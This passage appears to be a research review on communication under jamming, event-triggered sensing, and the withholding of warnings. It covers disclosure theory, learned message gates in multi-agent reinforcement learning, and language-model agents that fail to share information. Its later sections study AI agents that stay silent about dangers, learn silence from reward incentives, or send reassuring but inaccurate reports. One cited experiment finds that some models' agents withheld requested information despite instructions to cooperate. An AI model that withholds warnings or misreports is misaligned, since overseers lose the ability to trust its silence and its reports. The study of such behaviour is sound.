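Over a long period, the terms that contain L dominate, so blockages begin at most once every τ_D seconds on average and take up at most a fraction 1/T of the time. The constants η and κ allow short bursts that exceed these averages. For example, if T is 2 and κ is 0.2 seconds, blockages take up at most about half of any long period, but a single one can last 0.4 seconds.

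The sensor tries to send a measurement every Δ seconds. Feng and Tesi prove that their controller keeps the machine stable whenever

1/T + Δ/τ_D < 1.

The first term is the share of time that blockages take up. The second accounts for the delay after each blockage. The sensor may wait almost Δ seconds after a blockage ends before its next attempt, so each blockage can stop communication for up to Δ seconds longer than it lasts. If the two terms add up to less than 1, some attempts must get through.

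No controller can do better across all the blocking patterns that these limits allow. Suppose the attacker sends a momentary pulse of noise at each attempt. The total blocked time is zero, so T can be infinite, but a blockage begins every Δ seconds, so Δ/τ_D equals 1. Every attempt fails, and no controller can steady an unstable machine without receiving measurements. The same number of pulses sent between attempts would do no harm. Feng and Tesi (2017) explain in *Networked Systems under Denial-of-Service* that a controller can cope with some patterns at or above the limit of 1, but not all of them.

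To reach this limit, the controller must predict the missing data. It runs a simulation of the machine, bases its commands on the simulated state, and resets the simulation whenever a real measurement arrives. De Persis and Tesi's simpler controller holds its last command during a blockage. The state may then grow while the channel is blocked, so blockages must take up a small enough share of the time for the controller to bring the state back down. For the machine described earlier, which has a single state x and a trigger set at a quarter of the state, their formula guarantees stability only if blockages take up less than about 9 percent of the time.

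Feng and Tesi compared the two approaches in a simulation of an unstable system with two state variables and a transmission attempt every 0.1 seconds. During a 50-second run, 52 blockages lasted a total of 38.8 seconds, and about 80 percent of attempts failed. The sum in the condition was about 0.88. The predicting controller kept the system stable, but the one that held its last command did not. The guarantee for holding commands required a sum below 0.032. That limit was very cautious, since in simulations the same controller kept the system stable at failure rates of up to about 40 percent.

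The predicting controller must be next to the motors or valves that carry out its commands, because an attacker could also block commands sent over the channel. If the controller is elsewhere, it can send a list of future commands with each message, as in Feng and Tesi's 2017 design. The machine works through the list during a blockage and then holds the last command. The list must cover a set fraction of the longest possible gap between messages. A longer list brings the design closer to tolerating as much blocking as a controller next to the motors or valves.

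### The longest gap between messages

A system can be stable on average and still go too long without a message to be safe. Feng and Tesi show that the time between two successful messages is at most

(κ + ηΔ) / (1 − 1/T − Δ/τ_D) + Δ.

If Δ = 0.1 seconds, T = 2, τ_D = 0.4 seconds, κ = 0.2 seconds and η = 1, the numerator is 0.3 and the denominator is 1 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The fraction is then 1.2 seconds and the bound is 1.3 seconds. Up to 12 attempts in a row could fail.

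The bound rises steeply as the sum in the stability condition approaches 1. If blockages begin every 0.25 seconds instead of every 0.4, the bound rises from 1.3 seconds to 3.1. The burst allowances also affect the bound, although they do not appear in the stability condition. With κ at 2 seconds, the bound would be 8.5 seconds and the system would still count as stable. A designer can shorten the gap by making the sensor try more often. Halving Δ to 0.05 seconds reduces the original bound to about 0.72 seconds.

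Whether 1.3 seconds is too long depends on the controller. If the single-state machine's controller holds its last command, the state follows the earlier formula x₀(2 − exp t), with t now in seconds. After ln 3, or about 1.1 seconds, the state is as far from zero as it was at the last message, but on the other side. After 1.3 seconds, it is 1.67 times as far.

A predicting controller does much better. Without disturbances, its simulation would match this machine exactly, so one accurate measurement would be enough. With disturbances, its prediction error after 1.3 seconds is at most 3.7 times the error in the last measurement plus 2.7 times the largest disturbance. If the measurement error and the largest disturbance are both 0.1, this bound is about 0.63.

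The same bound can be used in a safety calculation. For Book and Bradley's drones, a gap of 1.3 seconds means that a neighbour could be up to 1.27 metres from its predicted position. That gap assumes that a drone tries to send a message every tenth of a second. If a distant drone sends only its five-second heartbeat, Δ is 5 and, with T still at 2, blockages must begin less than once every ten seconds on average for the condition to hold. Even if they begin only every 20 seconds, the bound on the gap is about 26 seconds, because one brief pulse of noise can destroy a heartbeat.

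### When the sender causes the silence

To a receiver, a withheld message looks the same as a blocked one. In the model, it amounts to a momentary blockage when the agent tries to send. Because the theorem allows for worst-case timing, it covers even an agent that chooses to withhold the messages whose loss does the most damage, as long as it stays within the limits. If an agent that should send every 0.1 seconds withholds 80 percent of its messages and nothing else is blocked, the longest gap with η at 1 is only 0.6 seconds.

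However, something has to enforce those limits. Doostmohammadian and Meskin (2020), in *Finite-Time Stability Under Denial of Service*, justify them by pointing to defences such as filtering and spreading, which restrict how long and how often a jammer can succeed. These defences cannot make a silent agent send. The paper also assumes that the sensor, controller and other parts of the system perform their specified actions, which rules out withholding.

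The guarantees also require the sender to keep trying to send messages. Feng and Tesi assume an attempt every Δ seconds whatever the machine is doing, though they expect the result to extend to irregular attempts. De Persis and Tesi use an event-triggered sensor, but it relies on acknowledgements. If a message isn't acknowledged, the sensor treats it as lost and keeps trying to send continuously until a message gets through.

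In *Towards Stabilization of Distributed Systems under Denial-of-Service*, Feng, Tesi and De Persis (2017) have several machines share a channel, sending only when triggered while it works and taking regular turns while it is blocked. This uses fewer messages than taking turns all the time and tolerates as much blocking. But an agent that withholds a message doesn't try to send it, so there is no missing acknowledgement to set off the retries.

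The limits are almost meaningless when warnings are rare. Suppose a warehouse robot checks its trigger rule ten times a second for an hour, and three of the 36,000 checks require a warning, but the robot withholds all three. If these were blocked messages in a stream of ten a second, Δ/τ_D would be about 0.0001, far below the limit of 1. Yet the other robots have received no warning. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that another message follows a tenth of a second later. This robot's next message may be twenty minutes away, so the relevant measure is the share of warnings withheld, which is 100%.

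Repeating each warning for as long as the danger lasts protects well against random losses but less well against withholding, because a fault or learned habit that suppresses the first warning will probably suppress the repeats too.

### What a quiet sensor reveals

Silence can also be useful evidence. Han, Mo and colleagues (2014), in *Stochastic Event-triggered Sensor Schedule for Remote State Estimation*, designed a sensor that is more likely to send a reading if it is surprising. In one version, the receiver, called the *estimator*, first sends the sensor the reading it expects. If the actual reading differs from this by z, the sensor stays silent with probability

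exp(−½ Z z²).

The designer chooses Z. If Z is 2, the sensor always stays silent when the reading is exactly as expected. It stays silent 37 percent of the time when the reading is off by 1, and 2 percent of the time when the reading is off by 2.

When no message arrives, the estimator can therefore infer that the reading was probably close to what it expected. Han and colleagues calculate this effect with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability from evidence. Silence has the same effect as receiving the expected reading from a less accurate sensor, one whose error variance is larger by 1/Z. Suppose the estimator's uncertainty about the state has a variance of 1, the sensor's error has a variance of 0.5, and 1/Z is 0.5. A message reduces the estimator's variance to 0.33, and silence reduces it to 0.5. If the sensor followed a fixed timetable, a moment without a message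 would leave the variance at 1.

The randomness in the rule keeps the calculation simple. With a fixed threshold, silence would rule out all readings beyond it. The estimator would then have to work with a bell curve whose tails are missing, which would make exact calculation impractical.

In either case, silence is informative only if the estimator knows the trigger rule and the sensor follows it. Han and colleagues also assume that the channel loses no messages. Xu, Mo and Xie (2018), in *Remote State Estimation with Stochastic Event-triggered Sensor Schedule*, instead let the channel lose a known share of messages at random. The estimator must then weight every possible history of losses by its probability. The number of histories doubles at every silent step, exceeding a million after 20 silent steps, so a practical estimator has to approximate.

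Withholding is even harder to allow for than channel loss. Engineers can measure a channel's loss rate in advance, and in this model the losses do not depend on what a message contains. But an agent might withhold messages at an unknown rate, and just when the readings matter most.

A receiver can become too confident if it mistakes a lost message for an unsurprising reading. In *Cooperative Robot Localization Using Event-triggered Estimation*, Ouimet, Iglesias and colleagues (2018) simulated robots that use one another's silence to estimate the whole team's positions. When communication was good, these robots estimated positions nearly as well as robots that shared every measurement. But each robot assumes that a silent teammate had nothing surprising to report, so it draws the same conclusion when a message is lost. Even with lost messages, the robots' estimates were still reasonably reliable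 in some circumstances.

A designer can avoid this by not using silence as evidence. Trimpe (2016), in *Predictive and Self Triggering for Event-based State Estimation*, notes that silence is informative when communication is perfect, but leaves this information out to keep the estimator simple. Such an estimator wastes some information when every sensor follows its rule, but a withheld message cannot make its estimate more certain.

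### How much a missing warning should reassure

A simple example shows how quickly withholding warnings makes silence less informative. Suppose 2 percent of periods are dangerous, and an honest agent warns in 95 percent of those and never raises a false alarm. Of 10,000 periods, 200 are dangerous, and the agent warns in 190 of them and misses 10. It is also silent in the 9,800 safe periods, so 10 of its 9,810 silent periods are dangerous. The probability of danger is therefore about 0.1 percent when the agent is silent, compared with 2 percent overall.

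The table compares this agent with others that detect danger equally well but withhold some of their warnings.

| Share of warnings withheld | Warnings sent | Silent periods | Dangerous silent periods | Danger, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 9,810 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Half | 95 | 9,905 | 105 | 1.1% |
| All | 0 | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

If the agent withholds half its warnings, an overseer who assumes it is honest will underestimate the danger about tenfold. If it withholds all of them, silence is no evidence of safety.

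If the agent may be withholding all warnings, a long silence should reassure the overseer little more than a short one. Suppose the probability of danger starts at 2 percent, any danger lasts through several checks, and an honest agent has a separate 5 percent chance of missing it each time. Two silent checks then lower the probability of danger to about 0.005 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the agent never sends warnings, one silent check lowers the probability only to about 0.3 percent. Further silent checks cannot bring it below 0.2 percent, because an agent that never sends warnings is silent whether or not there is danger.

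The overseer could try to estimate the withholding rate by counting warnings, but would also need an independent estimate of how often danger occurs, since a low count might mean there was little danger. Counting also takes a long time, because even over 100 periods, an honest agent in this example has a 15 percent chance of sending no warning, compared with 38 percent for an agent that withholds half its warnings.

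### Why silence can count as bad news

So far the sender's behaviour has been fixed, but a sender might adapt to how the receiver reacts to silence. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied this with a seller who knows a product's quality and earns a commission that rises with sales. The seller can withhold information but cannot lie, for instance because a demonstration would expose the lie.

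Suppose product quality is a whole number from 1 to 10, with each equally likely. If buyers assumed that a silent seller's product was average, at 5.5, every seller with a 6 or better would reveal their product's quality. The remaining silent sellers would have products from 1 to 5, averaging 3, so those with a 4 or 5 would reveal theirs too. The average would fall to 2, and the process would continue until only sellers with a 1 had no reason to speak.

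Economists call this *unravelling*. Buyers end up assuming the worst about anything a seller withholds, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and sellers disclose everything. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman, whose *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* also appeared in 1981.

For agents, the equivalent would be an overseer who treats silence as a sign of danger, which would give every safe agent an incentive to report that it is safe. This would reveal which agents are in danger, but risk-triggered communication saves messages by letting silence mean safety, and that saving would disappear if every safe agent had to keep reporting. A heartbeat is a compromise because it makes silence suspicious only after a set time.

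Unravelling also requires buyers to know when a seller is keeping something back. Milgrom's model in effect lets them verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, gave two theories of why managers still withhold information that would affect their firm's share price but not its future earnings. In the theory that later work took up, investors are not sure whether the manager has any information. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and pass for one with no news.

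The effect is surprisingly strong. Suppose firms' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a share q of managers have no information. The others reveal their firm's value only if it is higher than the price investors would pay for a silent firm. This price works out as

100 × √q / (1 + √q).

If a quarter of managers have no information, silent firms are worth 33 on average, and managers whose firms are worth less than that say nothing. If only 1 percent have no information, managers whose firms are worth less than 9 can still withhold that information. If 98 percent have none, the value below which managers stay silent is almost 50, and a manager with bad news loses almost nothing by staying silent.

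The cost of sending a message can also prevent full disclosure, but only if it is high enough. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), unravelling fails only if some managers would be worse off paying to disclose than revealing the worst possible news for free. A small charge per message would therefore not explain silence in a model like Milgrom's, where buyers know that the seller has information.

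Milgrom also analysed a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of information, and found an outcome in which the seller always reports the most favourable ones. An overseer who can read only a few reports a day and lets the agents choose them may get a similarly flattering selection.

### Which assumptions hold for trained agents

Dye's assumption fits these agents best, because an overseer usually cannot tell whether a silent agent had anything to report. An agent that seldom meets danger resembles the case in which 98 percent of managers have no news. When it is silent, it nearly always had nothing to report, so a withheld warning is hard to notice.

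Milgrom's assumption that reports are truthful holds only where the overseer can check them, for instance against a second sensor. A language model can report that all is well when it is not. Penalising such a model for silence without checking its reports would probably produce more reassuring messages, not more accurate ones.

The theory also assumes that senders choose whatever benefits them most, given how receivers will react. Training could produce such an agent if its reward depended on those reactions, for example if it lost points whenever an accident followed a silence. If training only penalised messages, the agent would have no such incentive to speak. If an agent withholds warnings because of a programming error, the overseer's scepticism will not change its behaviour.

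Receivers may not behave as the theory assumes either. Milgrom's buyers distrust silence and believe reports. In *Four Bridges* (2026), language-model agents played a game in which one of them knew which room was deadly. In 79 runs, the informed agent acted honestly, yet about half of the 237 uninformed agents expressed scepticism about its warnings. Of the sceptical agents, 44 percent entered the deadly room, compared with 21 percent of the others.

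These figures do not prove that scepticism caused the deaths. The paper tests one other explanation, that agents doubted a warning because a proposed plan had already assigned them to the deadly room. But only 15 agents were in that position when the first warning arrived, and they were less sceptical than the rest (20 percent against 54 percent). An honest warning can therefore fail to protect agents like these even when it arrives.

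## Learned agents that decide when to speak

Engineers wrote the trigger rules for the drones, cars and aircraft described so far, but other agents learn theirs. Such an agent has a *gate*, the part that decides at each step whether to send a message. Whether the agent sends a warning depends on which choices earned reward during training.

### How rewards shape a gate

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to higher rewards. A gate has two actions, sending and staying silent. At each step it computes a probability p and sends at random with that probability, so that it tries both.

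A common training method called REINFORCE adjusts a score that determines p. The score moves towards the action just taken if the reward that followed was better than usual, and away from it if the reward was worse. On average, the change in the score is proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (average reward after sending − average reward after silence).

The probability of sending a message, p, rises if more reward follows sending than silence, and falls if more follows silence. A message's benefit to others affects p only if it also affects the sender's reward.

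The factor p × (1 − p), where p is the gate's probability of sending a message, makes silence hard to unlearn because it scales how fast the gate's score changes. The factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01, so the same difference in reward changes the score about 25 times more slowly. A gate with p at 0.01 also rarely tries sending a warning during danger. If danger arises in 2 percent of steps, it does so only about once every 5,000 steps.

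### When silence earns more

Suppose warehouse robot A notices a spill in an aisle that robot B is about to enter. If A warns B, both robots deliver their loads. If A stays silent, B slips and only A delivers. Each delivery is worth 10 points, and in some versions A loses 1 point for sending a message. The table gives A's reward under five schemes.

| What A is rewarded for | A warns | A stays silent | What A learns |
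|---|---|---|---|
| Average of both robots' deliveries | 10 | 5 | To warn |
| The same average, minus the message cost | 9 | 5 | To warn |
| Its own delivery | 10 | 10 | No preference |
| Its own delivery, minus the message cost | 9 | 10 | Silence |
| Its own delivery, divided by the number of robots that deliver | 5 | 10 | Silence |

In every row, the group delivers two loads if A warns B and one if A stays silent, so a warning always has a net benefit for the group. In the last two rows, A learns to stay silent without any plan to harm B.

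Even a shared reward can produce too few warnings if A is unsure of the danger. In the second row, A loses 1 point for every warning and gains 5 if the danger is real, so it learns to warn only when the probability of danger is above 20 percent. For the group, a warning about a real danger saves a delivery worth 10 points, so warning is worthwhile above 10 percent. Between 10 and 20 percent, A learns to stay silent even though a warning would help the group.

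The table also assumes that B acts on warnings. If B ignores them, A gains nothing by sending them, and if A sends nothing useful, B has no reason to start heeding them. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) matches to a channel that learning agents ignore. For a warning system to be useful, training must produce informative messages, which learning researchers study, and those messages must persist once agents are using them, which game theorists study.

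### Predators that stop sending

*Learning When to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) tested what communication gates learn when agents' interests agree or conflict. In its design, IC3Net, each agent has a memory of 128 numbers, which it updates from its observations and messages. The gate is a small network that uses this memory to determine whether the agent will send at the next step. The message is the memory itself, and each agent receives the average of the others' messages, with silent agents counted as zeros. There is no penalty for sending.

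Each agent learns from its own reward. In CommNet, an earlier design, agents always sent messages and learned from the group's average reward, which makes it hard to tell which agent's actions helped.

In the main test, predators with limited vision search a grid for a prey that cannot move. A predator loses 0.05 points per step until it reaches the prey. After that, its reward per step depends on the version of the game:

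- in the cooperative version, 0.05 times the number of predators at the prey,
- in the mixed version, 0.05 however many are there, and
- in the competitive version, 0.05 divided by the number there.

When a second predator arrives, the first one's reward doubles in the cooperative version and halves in the competitive one. To study the gates, Singh and colleagues used a 5 × 5 grid and gave the prey a gate too. The prey earned 0.05 points per step until a predator reached it, and nothing afterwards.

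Cooperative predators sent messages at almost every step, while competitive predators rarely sent any and stopped once they reached the prey. Before then, sharing information could still help a predator find the prey sooner. In the mixed version, where messages neither helped nor hurt the sender, predators sent them some of the time. The prey learned to stay silent in all three versions, although it sent messages early in training in the cooperative one. Agents searching for an enemy unit in the video game StarCraft behaved similarly to the predators in both the cooperative and competitive versions.

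IC3Net also improved performance. In the mixed game on a 20 × 20 grid, ten predators finished in 52.4 steps on average, compared with 75.0 for agents that had individual rewards but could not communicate and 76.5 for CommNet. In StarCraft, ten units found the enemy on the smaller of two maps in 64 percent of games, compared with 35 percent for the agents that could not communicate and 9 percent for CommNet. In a StarCraft battle, where staying together was enough to win most games, IC3Net did no better than CommNet.

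Individual rewards, rather than the gate, produced the improvement on the 20 × 20 grid. When Singh and colleagues kept the individual rewards but held the gate open, the predators needed only 50.2 steps. However, individual rewards also make silence advantageous when agents' interests conflict, so a designer who adopts them for better performance may get withheld messages as a side effect.

These were small simulated agents, and the information they kept back could reveal a location but was not a safety warning. Nothing had instructed them to send it, so their silence was not withholding in the strict sense. An agent with a learned gate always obeys its trigger rule, because the gate is that rule. An overseer can therefore identify withholding only by comparing when the agent sends messages with a separate statement of when it should.

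One of the paper's tasks did involve danger, because cars that could not see one another had to cross a junction. Each car in a collision lost 10 points. On medium difficulty, the IC3Net cars succeeded in 89 percent of runs, compared with 3 percent for cars without communication. But Singh and colleagues fixed the gate open for this task, so the cars could not withhold a message that could have prevented a collision.

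### What a price on messages does

A penalty for sending messages can reduce communication even when agents have the same goal. *MUTE* (Zuo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared gates with and without such a penalty on three cooperative tasks. Agents sent messages at 93 to 98 percent of opportunities without the penalty and at 26 to 43 percent with it. Performance held up in two tasks, but in a StarCraft battle the win rate fell from 89 to 67 percent. The 67 percent figure has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true fall could be much smaller or larger.

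Zuo and colleagues attribute the constant sending to the team's shared, delayed reward, which makes it hard to tell whether any single message was needed. It should be just as hard to tell the value of a single warning. Their method therefore first trains agents with unlimited communication. A second network then estimates how much each message adds to the team's future reward, and further training suppresses the messages that add least. In the StarCraft battle, these agents sent messages 6 percent of the time and won 77 percent of games.

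If two agents send the same information, the method aims to keep only one message. This saves bandwidth in a game, but a duplicate warning is useful if the first one may be lost or withheld.

The timing of the message penalty also matters. Kesper, Trimpe and Baumann (2023), in *Toward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Event-Triggered Control*, trained three simulated walkers to carry a package together and penalized them for each message. The gates quickly learned to send nothing while the walkers were still learning to move, and training stalled because the walkers could not cooperate without information about one another. They solved this by delaying the gates' learning until the walkers had practised with frequent messages. In the best of ten runs, the walkers moved the package forward with about 55 percent less communication.

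Agents are sometimes right to learn to stay silent. In Shibata, Jimbo and Matsubara (2021), *Deep reinforcement learning of event-triggered communication and control for multi-agent cooperative transport*, simulated robots were penalized for fetching data from one another. Robots rigidly attached to a load almost stopped fetching data, yet moved the load about as well as robots that exchanged everything. Each robot already knew the load's position and destination. A low message count therefore does not show whether a gate has learned to omit useless messages or important ones.

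### A price set by the bandwidth

In the experiments above, the designers chose the message cost. *Event-Triggered Communication Network with Limited-Bandwidth Constraint for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) instead derives it from a bandwidth limit. Its design, ETCNet, first trains agents that always send messages. It then freezes what they have learned and trains only the gate, which compares an agent's current message with the last one it sent. Receivers keep using the last message until a new one arrives.

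A formula converts the bandwidth into the largest share of steps at which an agent may send. Training then gives the gate a reward of

task reward − λ × (1 if the agent sends, 0 if it does not).

The price λ rises while the agents exceed the limit and falls while they are below it.

In one task, two agents each had to reach a moving destination that only the other could see. The formula limited sending to about 50 percent of steps, but the calculation seems to measure the channel's capacity in bits and the messages in a unit 1.44 times larger. In consistent units, the limit would be about 35 percent. ETCNet's trained agents sent messages at 46 percent of steps and finished in 16.5 steps on average, almost as fast as agents that always sent (16.2). Three other methods for limited bandwidth needed 34 to 39 steps. With less bandwidth, ETCNet's agents sent at 24 or 14 percent of steps and still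 performed almost as well.

The gate could withhold a message even when the agent saw a change. In one run, an agent saw its partner's destination move but sent nothing because the old message still led the partner in the right direction. It sent a new message when the old one would have misled its partner.

Hu and colleagues tested only cooperative tasks without rare emergencies. The penalty for sending a message, λ, is the same for a routine update and an urgent warning, so the gate will send the warning only if it has learned that the warning is worth more than λ. The communication limit also applies to average use and reserves no capacity for danger. Receivers keep using the last message, and nothing makes them more cautious as it ages. Book and Bradley's growing spheres do add such caution. Kesper and colleagues give each walker a timer showing the age of its information, so it can at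 least learn to be more cautious.

An agent with a strict message budget can use it up before danger arises, and then it cannot report the hazard. In Gupta, Yakolli and Gautam (2026), *Early to Share, Late to Save*, two simulated agents followed written directions through a building, and each could send a fixed number of messages. With a budget of three messages, they sent almost all of them in the first three steps, and they were slightly more confident about their next move when they sent a message than when they did not. Messages barely changed their success rate in unfamiliar buildings, which was 8.9 percent with messages and 8.7 percent without.

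The gate, which decides when an agent sends its view to its partner, learned from labelled examples instead of rewards. The labels are flawed because they mark the steps at which the agent was wrong and its partner was right. The gate therefore learns to send the mistaken agent's view to the partner, when the agent needs the partner's view.

### Sending when beliefs differ

Kaman (2026), in *When to Communicate*, replaces IC3Net's learned gate with a fixed rule. Each agent converts its memory into a *belief*, a set of probabilities over eight categories that add up to 1. The categories have no assigned meaning. Agent A sends to agent B if A's belief differs enough from B's, as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. This is the sum over all categories of

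A's probability × ln(A's probability / B's probability).

The divergence is zero if the beliefs are identical, but it is not symmetric. Suppose there are only two categories, and A's probabilities are 90 and 10 percent while B's are 50 and 50. A's divergence from B is 0.37, and B's from A is 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, B sends to A, but A, the agent that has learned something, does not send to B.

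Kaman tested the fixed rule in the mixed predator-prey game. On a 10 × 10 grid, IC3Net succeeded in 88.6 percent of runs and did better than the rule at every threshold. On a 20 × 20 grid, the rule did best at a threshold of 0.5, where it succeeded in 42 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for IC3Net, and reduced the average number of steps from 75.3 to 73.8.

The evidence for an advantage on the larger grid is weak. Kaman chose the best of four thresholds using the same runs on which he or she reported performance, and the difference in steps is smaller than the variation between runs of IC3Net. Kaman's version of IC3Net also took far more steps than the 52.4 that Singh and colleagues reported, and did no better than their agents without communication. Kaman attributes this to tuning that their 2018 paper did not describe.

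Kaman argues that a fixed rule makes communication more stable during training, but by the paper's own measure, the communication rate on the larger grid varied more under the fixed rule than under IC3Net at all four thresholds.

The paper's account of the first step is also inconsistent. It states that all agents communicate at this step because they start with identical beliefs and their divergence is therefore zero. But the rule requires the divergence to exceed the threshold, so no agent should send when it is zero.

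### Does a fixed rule prevent withholding?

Under a fixed rule, training no longer adjusts the decision to send a message, which removes the most direct way for an agent to learn to stay silent. An overseer with a record of both agents' beliefs can also calculate whether a message was due.

But the rule depends on the quality of the agents' beliefs, which in turn depends on training. Kaman describes the layer that produces the beliefs as trained along with the rest of the agent. Yet the paper uses the beliefs only in the gate, which passes no training signal back, so the described method would not adjust that layer. The beliefs may therefore reflect arbitrary differences between the agents' memories instead of disagreement about the world. If designers did train the layer on the agents' rewards, competitive agents might learn beliefs that stay below the threshold.

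Agents could also act in ways that avoid triggering the rule. If reporting a hazard led to lower reward, reinforcement learning could favour routes on which the agent never observes one. The agent would then never be required to send a message, and a check of the records would find no violation. The rule also does not control what a message contains. An agent whose memory barely represents the hazard could send a message on time that tells the others nothing useful.

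A more basic problem is that A needs B's belief before it can decide whether to send. Kaman uses beliefs from the previous step, which avoids a circular calculation but doesn't explain how A learned B's previous belief. In a simulation, one program can read both agents' beliefs. Real robots would have to exchange beliefs at every step, or report them to a central computer. Sending eight probabilities uses less bandwidth than sending a memory of 128 numbers, but the robots would no longer be silent, and a robot could still report a false belief.

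*The Cost of Consensus* (Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using only the sender's belief to decide when to send. Four simulated agents search a grid for a target, updating their beliefs by a fixed formula. An agent sends its belief when its *entropy*, a measure of its uncertainty, has changed by at least 0.2 since its last message. This rule cut messages by more than 98 percent compared with sending beliefs at every step. It also reduced how often the agents agreed on a wrong location, which happened when they repeatedly combined one another's beliefs.

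Under Kaman's rule, agents that share the same mistake have no reason to communicate. The rule can also miss a change in what an agent believes, because entropy measures only how certain the agent is, not what it is certain about. Suppose a robot is 90 percent sure that an aisle is clear, then sees a spill and becomes 90 percent sure that it is blocked. If this happens in a single step, the robot's entropy is the same as before, so it sends nothing.

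### Training with safety constraints

Designers can also let a trained controller choose the timing of updates but override it when a safety check fails. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, trained a controller to choose a command and how long to wait before the next update. A fixed check predicts the machine's state at the end of the wait. If the predicted state is beyond a set limit, a conventional controller takes over and the wait becomes as short as possible.

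The version with the override produced no hard safety violations in simulations of a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a simplified drone. When a penalty in the reward replaced the override, the violation rate reached 35 percent on the simplified drone. Neither version produced violations on a more detailed drone model.

Haroon and colleagues also tested a fixed timetable with the same average interval as the learned one, a comparison missing from Book and Bradley's study. The fixed timetable failed on all the machines, so it mattered when the controller sent updates, not just how many it sent.

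The system has one controller and no teammates to warn. A team could adopt the same principle by adding a fixed rule that forces a warning regardless of the gate's output. A penalty on sending messages could then no longer suppress the warning, but the rule would still depend on the agent's estimate of danger to someone else.

In *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated drones had to keep the reliability of their broadcasts to one another above a required level, and a learner without this constraint failed to do so. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines conflicting incentives using a relay drone that can distort the information it passes on, but that information is about targets rather than dangers.

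None of these experiments tests whether a trained gate withholds a warning of danger, and there may be no published test of this. The junction task could provide one if the gate could close. Since a car in a collision loses points itself, the test would need a third car that could see two others about to collide. Researchers could then compare how often the third car warned them when it shared their penalty, when it did not, and when it lost points for each message it sent.

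## Language-model agents that hold information back

A language model has no separate gate that decides when to send a message. An agent built on one reads its instructions and recent events as text, then writes its next actions, which may include a message to another agent. Because the instructions are in ordinary language, they can specify what the agent should report, and an overseer can compare that with what it sent. There may be no published test of whether such agents withhold a warning of physical danger that they had clear orders to send, but several experiments come close.

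An agent in these experiments can fail to send a message for different reasons. Suppose a language-model agent in the warehouse has seen a spill and does not report it. It may have lost track of the spill because it is handling too many messages, which is *incapacity*. It may not realise that another robot is heading that way, which is *misjudged relevance*. Training may have left it with a *learned habit* of finishing its own deliveries and reporting only successes. Or it may be following a *strategy*, keeping quiet because a warning would put it at a disadvantage. A clearer instruction might correct the habit without helping an agent that is handling too many messages.

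### Sharing that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests whether agents share information when they lose nothing by doing so. Ten copies of the same model work for a fictional company for twenty rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with a different set. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory shows who holds what.

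Agents can request pieces of information, send them and submit finished tasks without limit and at no cost, and a sender keeps a copy of what it sends. A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, so sending a piece neither helps nor hurts the sender. Every agent is instructed to maximise the whole group's revenue, to cooperate, and to send information that others request. An agent that leaves a request unanswered is therefore withholding in the strict sense, unlike the predators that learned to close their gates.

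Yadav and colleagues use as their ceiling the roughly 204 tasks completed by a simple program that always asks, answers and submits. Agents might fall short because they don't answer requests, or because they don't ask for the right pieces or forget to submit. To separate unwillingness from inability, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software makes every request, the agents only have to answer and submit, so a low total suggests they are unwilling to share. When software answers every request, the agents only have to ask and submit, so a low total suggests they are unable to do the work.

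The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of the ceiling. The last column comes from a further test in which agents earned a bonus for sharing.

| Model | Ordinary runs | Requests automated | Replies automated | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 79.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 61.7 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 67.3 |
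| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 33.4 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 7.0 |

OpenAI's o3 reached only 15 percent of the ceiling when it answered requests from software, but 95 percent when software answered its requests. Since o3 could clearly ask and submit, Yadav and colleagues conclude that its agents withheld information, as did those of o3-mini and GPT-5-mini. Gemini-2.5-Flash's agents shared readily but were poor at asking.

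The paper also reports that a model's general capability does not predict how well its groups perform. The correlation was 0.16, but with only eight models the true value could plausibly be between about −0.6 and 0.8.

### Unwilling or overloaded?

The case for deliberate withholding is weakest for o3-mini. In ordinary runs, its groups completed 103 tasks, which required exchanging hundreds of pieces of information, and they answered 95 percent of requests, according to the main results. When software made the requests instead, the groups completed only 35 tasks. The agents' interests had not changed, so unwillingness alone cannot explain the drop.

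In every round, the software asked every listed holder for every missing piece, and the number of messages in a run rose from roughly 450 to roughly 820. The agents still answered 76.5 percent of requests, but they submitted only 61 percent of the tasks for which they held all four pieces. About 58 tasks were ready, and 23 of those earned nothing because they were never submitted. The agents had presumably lost track of their work, since they failed to collect their own revenue.

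Overload or confusion also explains part of o3's result. When requests were automated, its agents submitted fewer than half of the tasks that were ready, but they submitted all of them when software handled the replies. Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 99 percent of the ceiling with the same kind of automated requests, so such overload is not inevitable.

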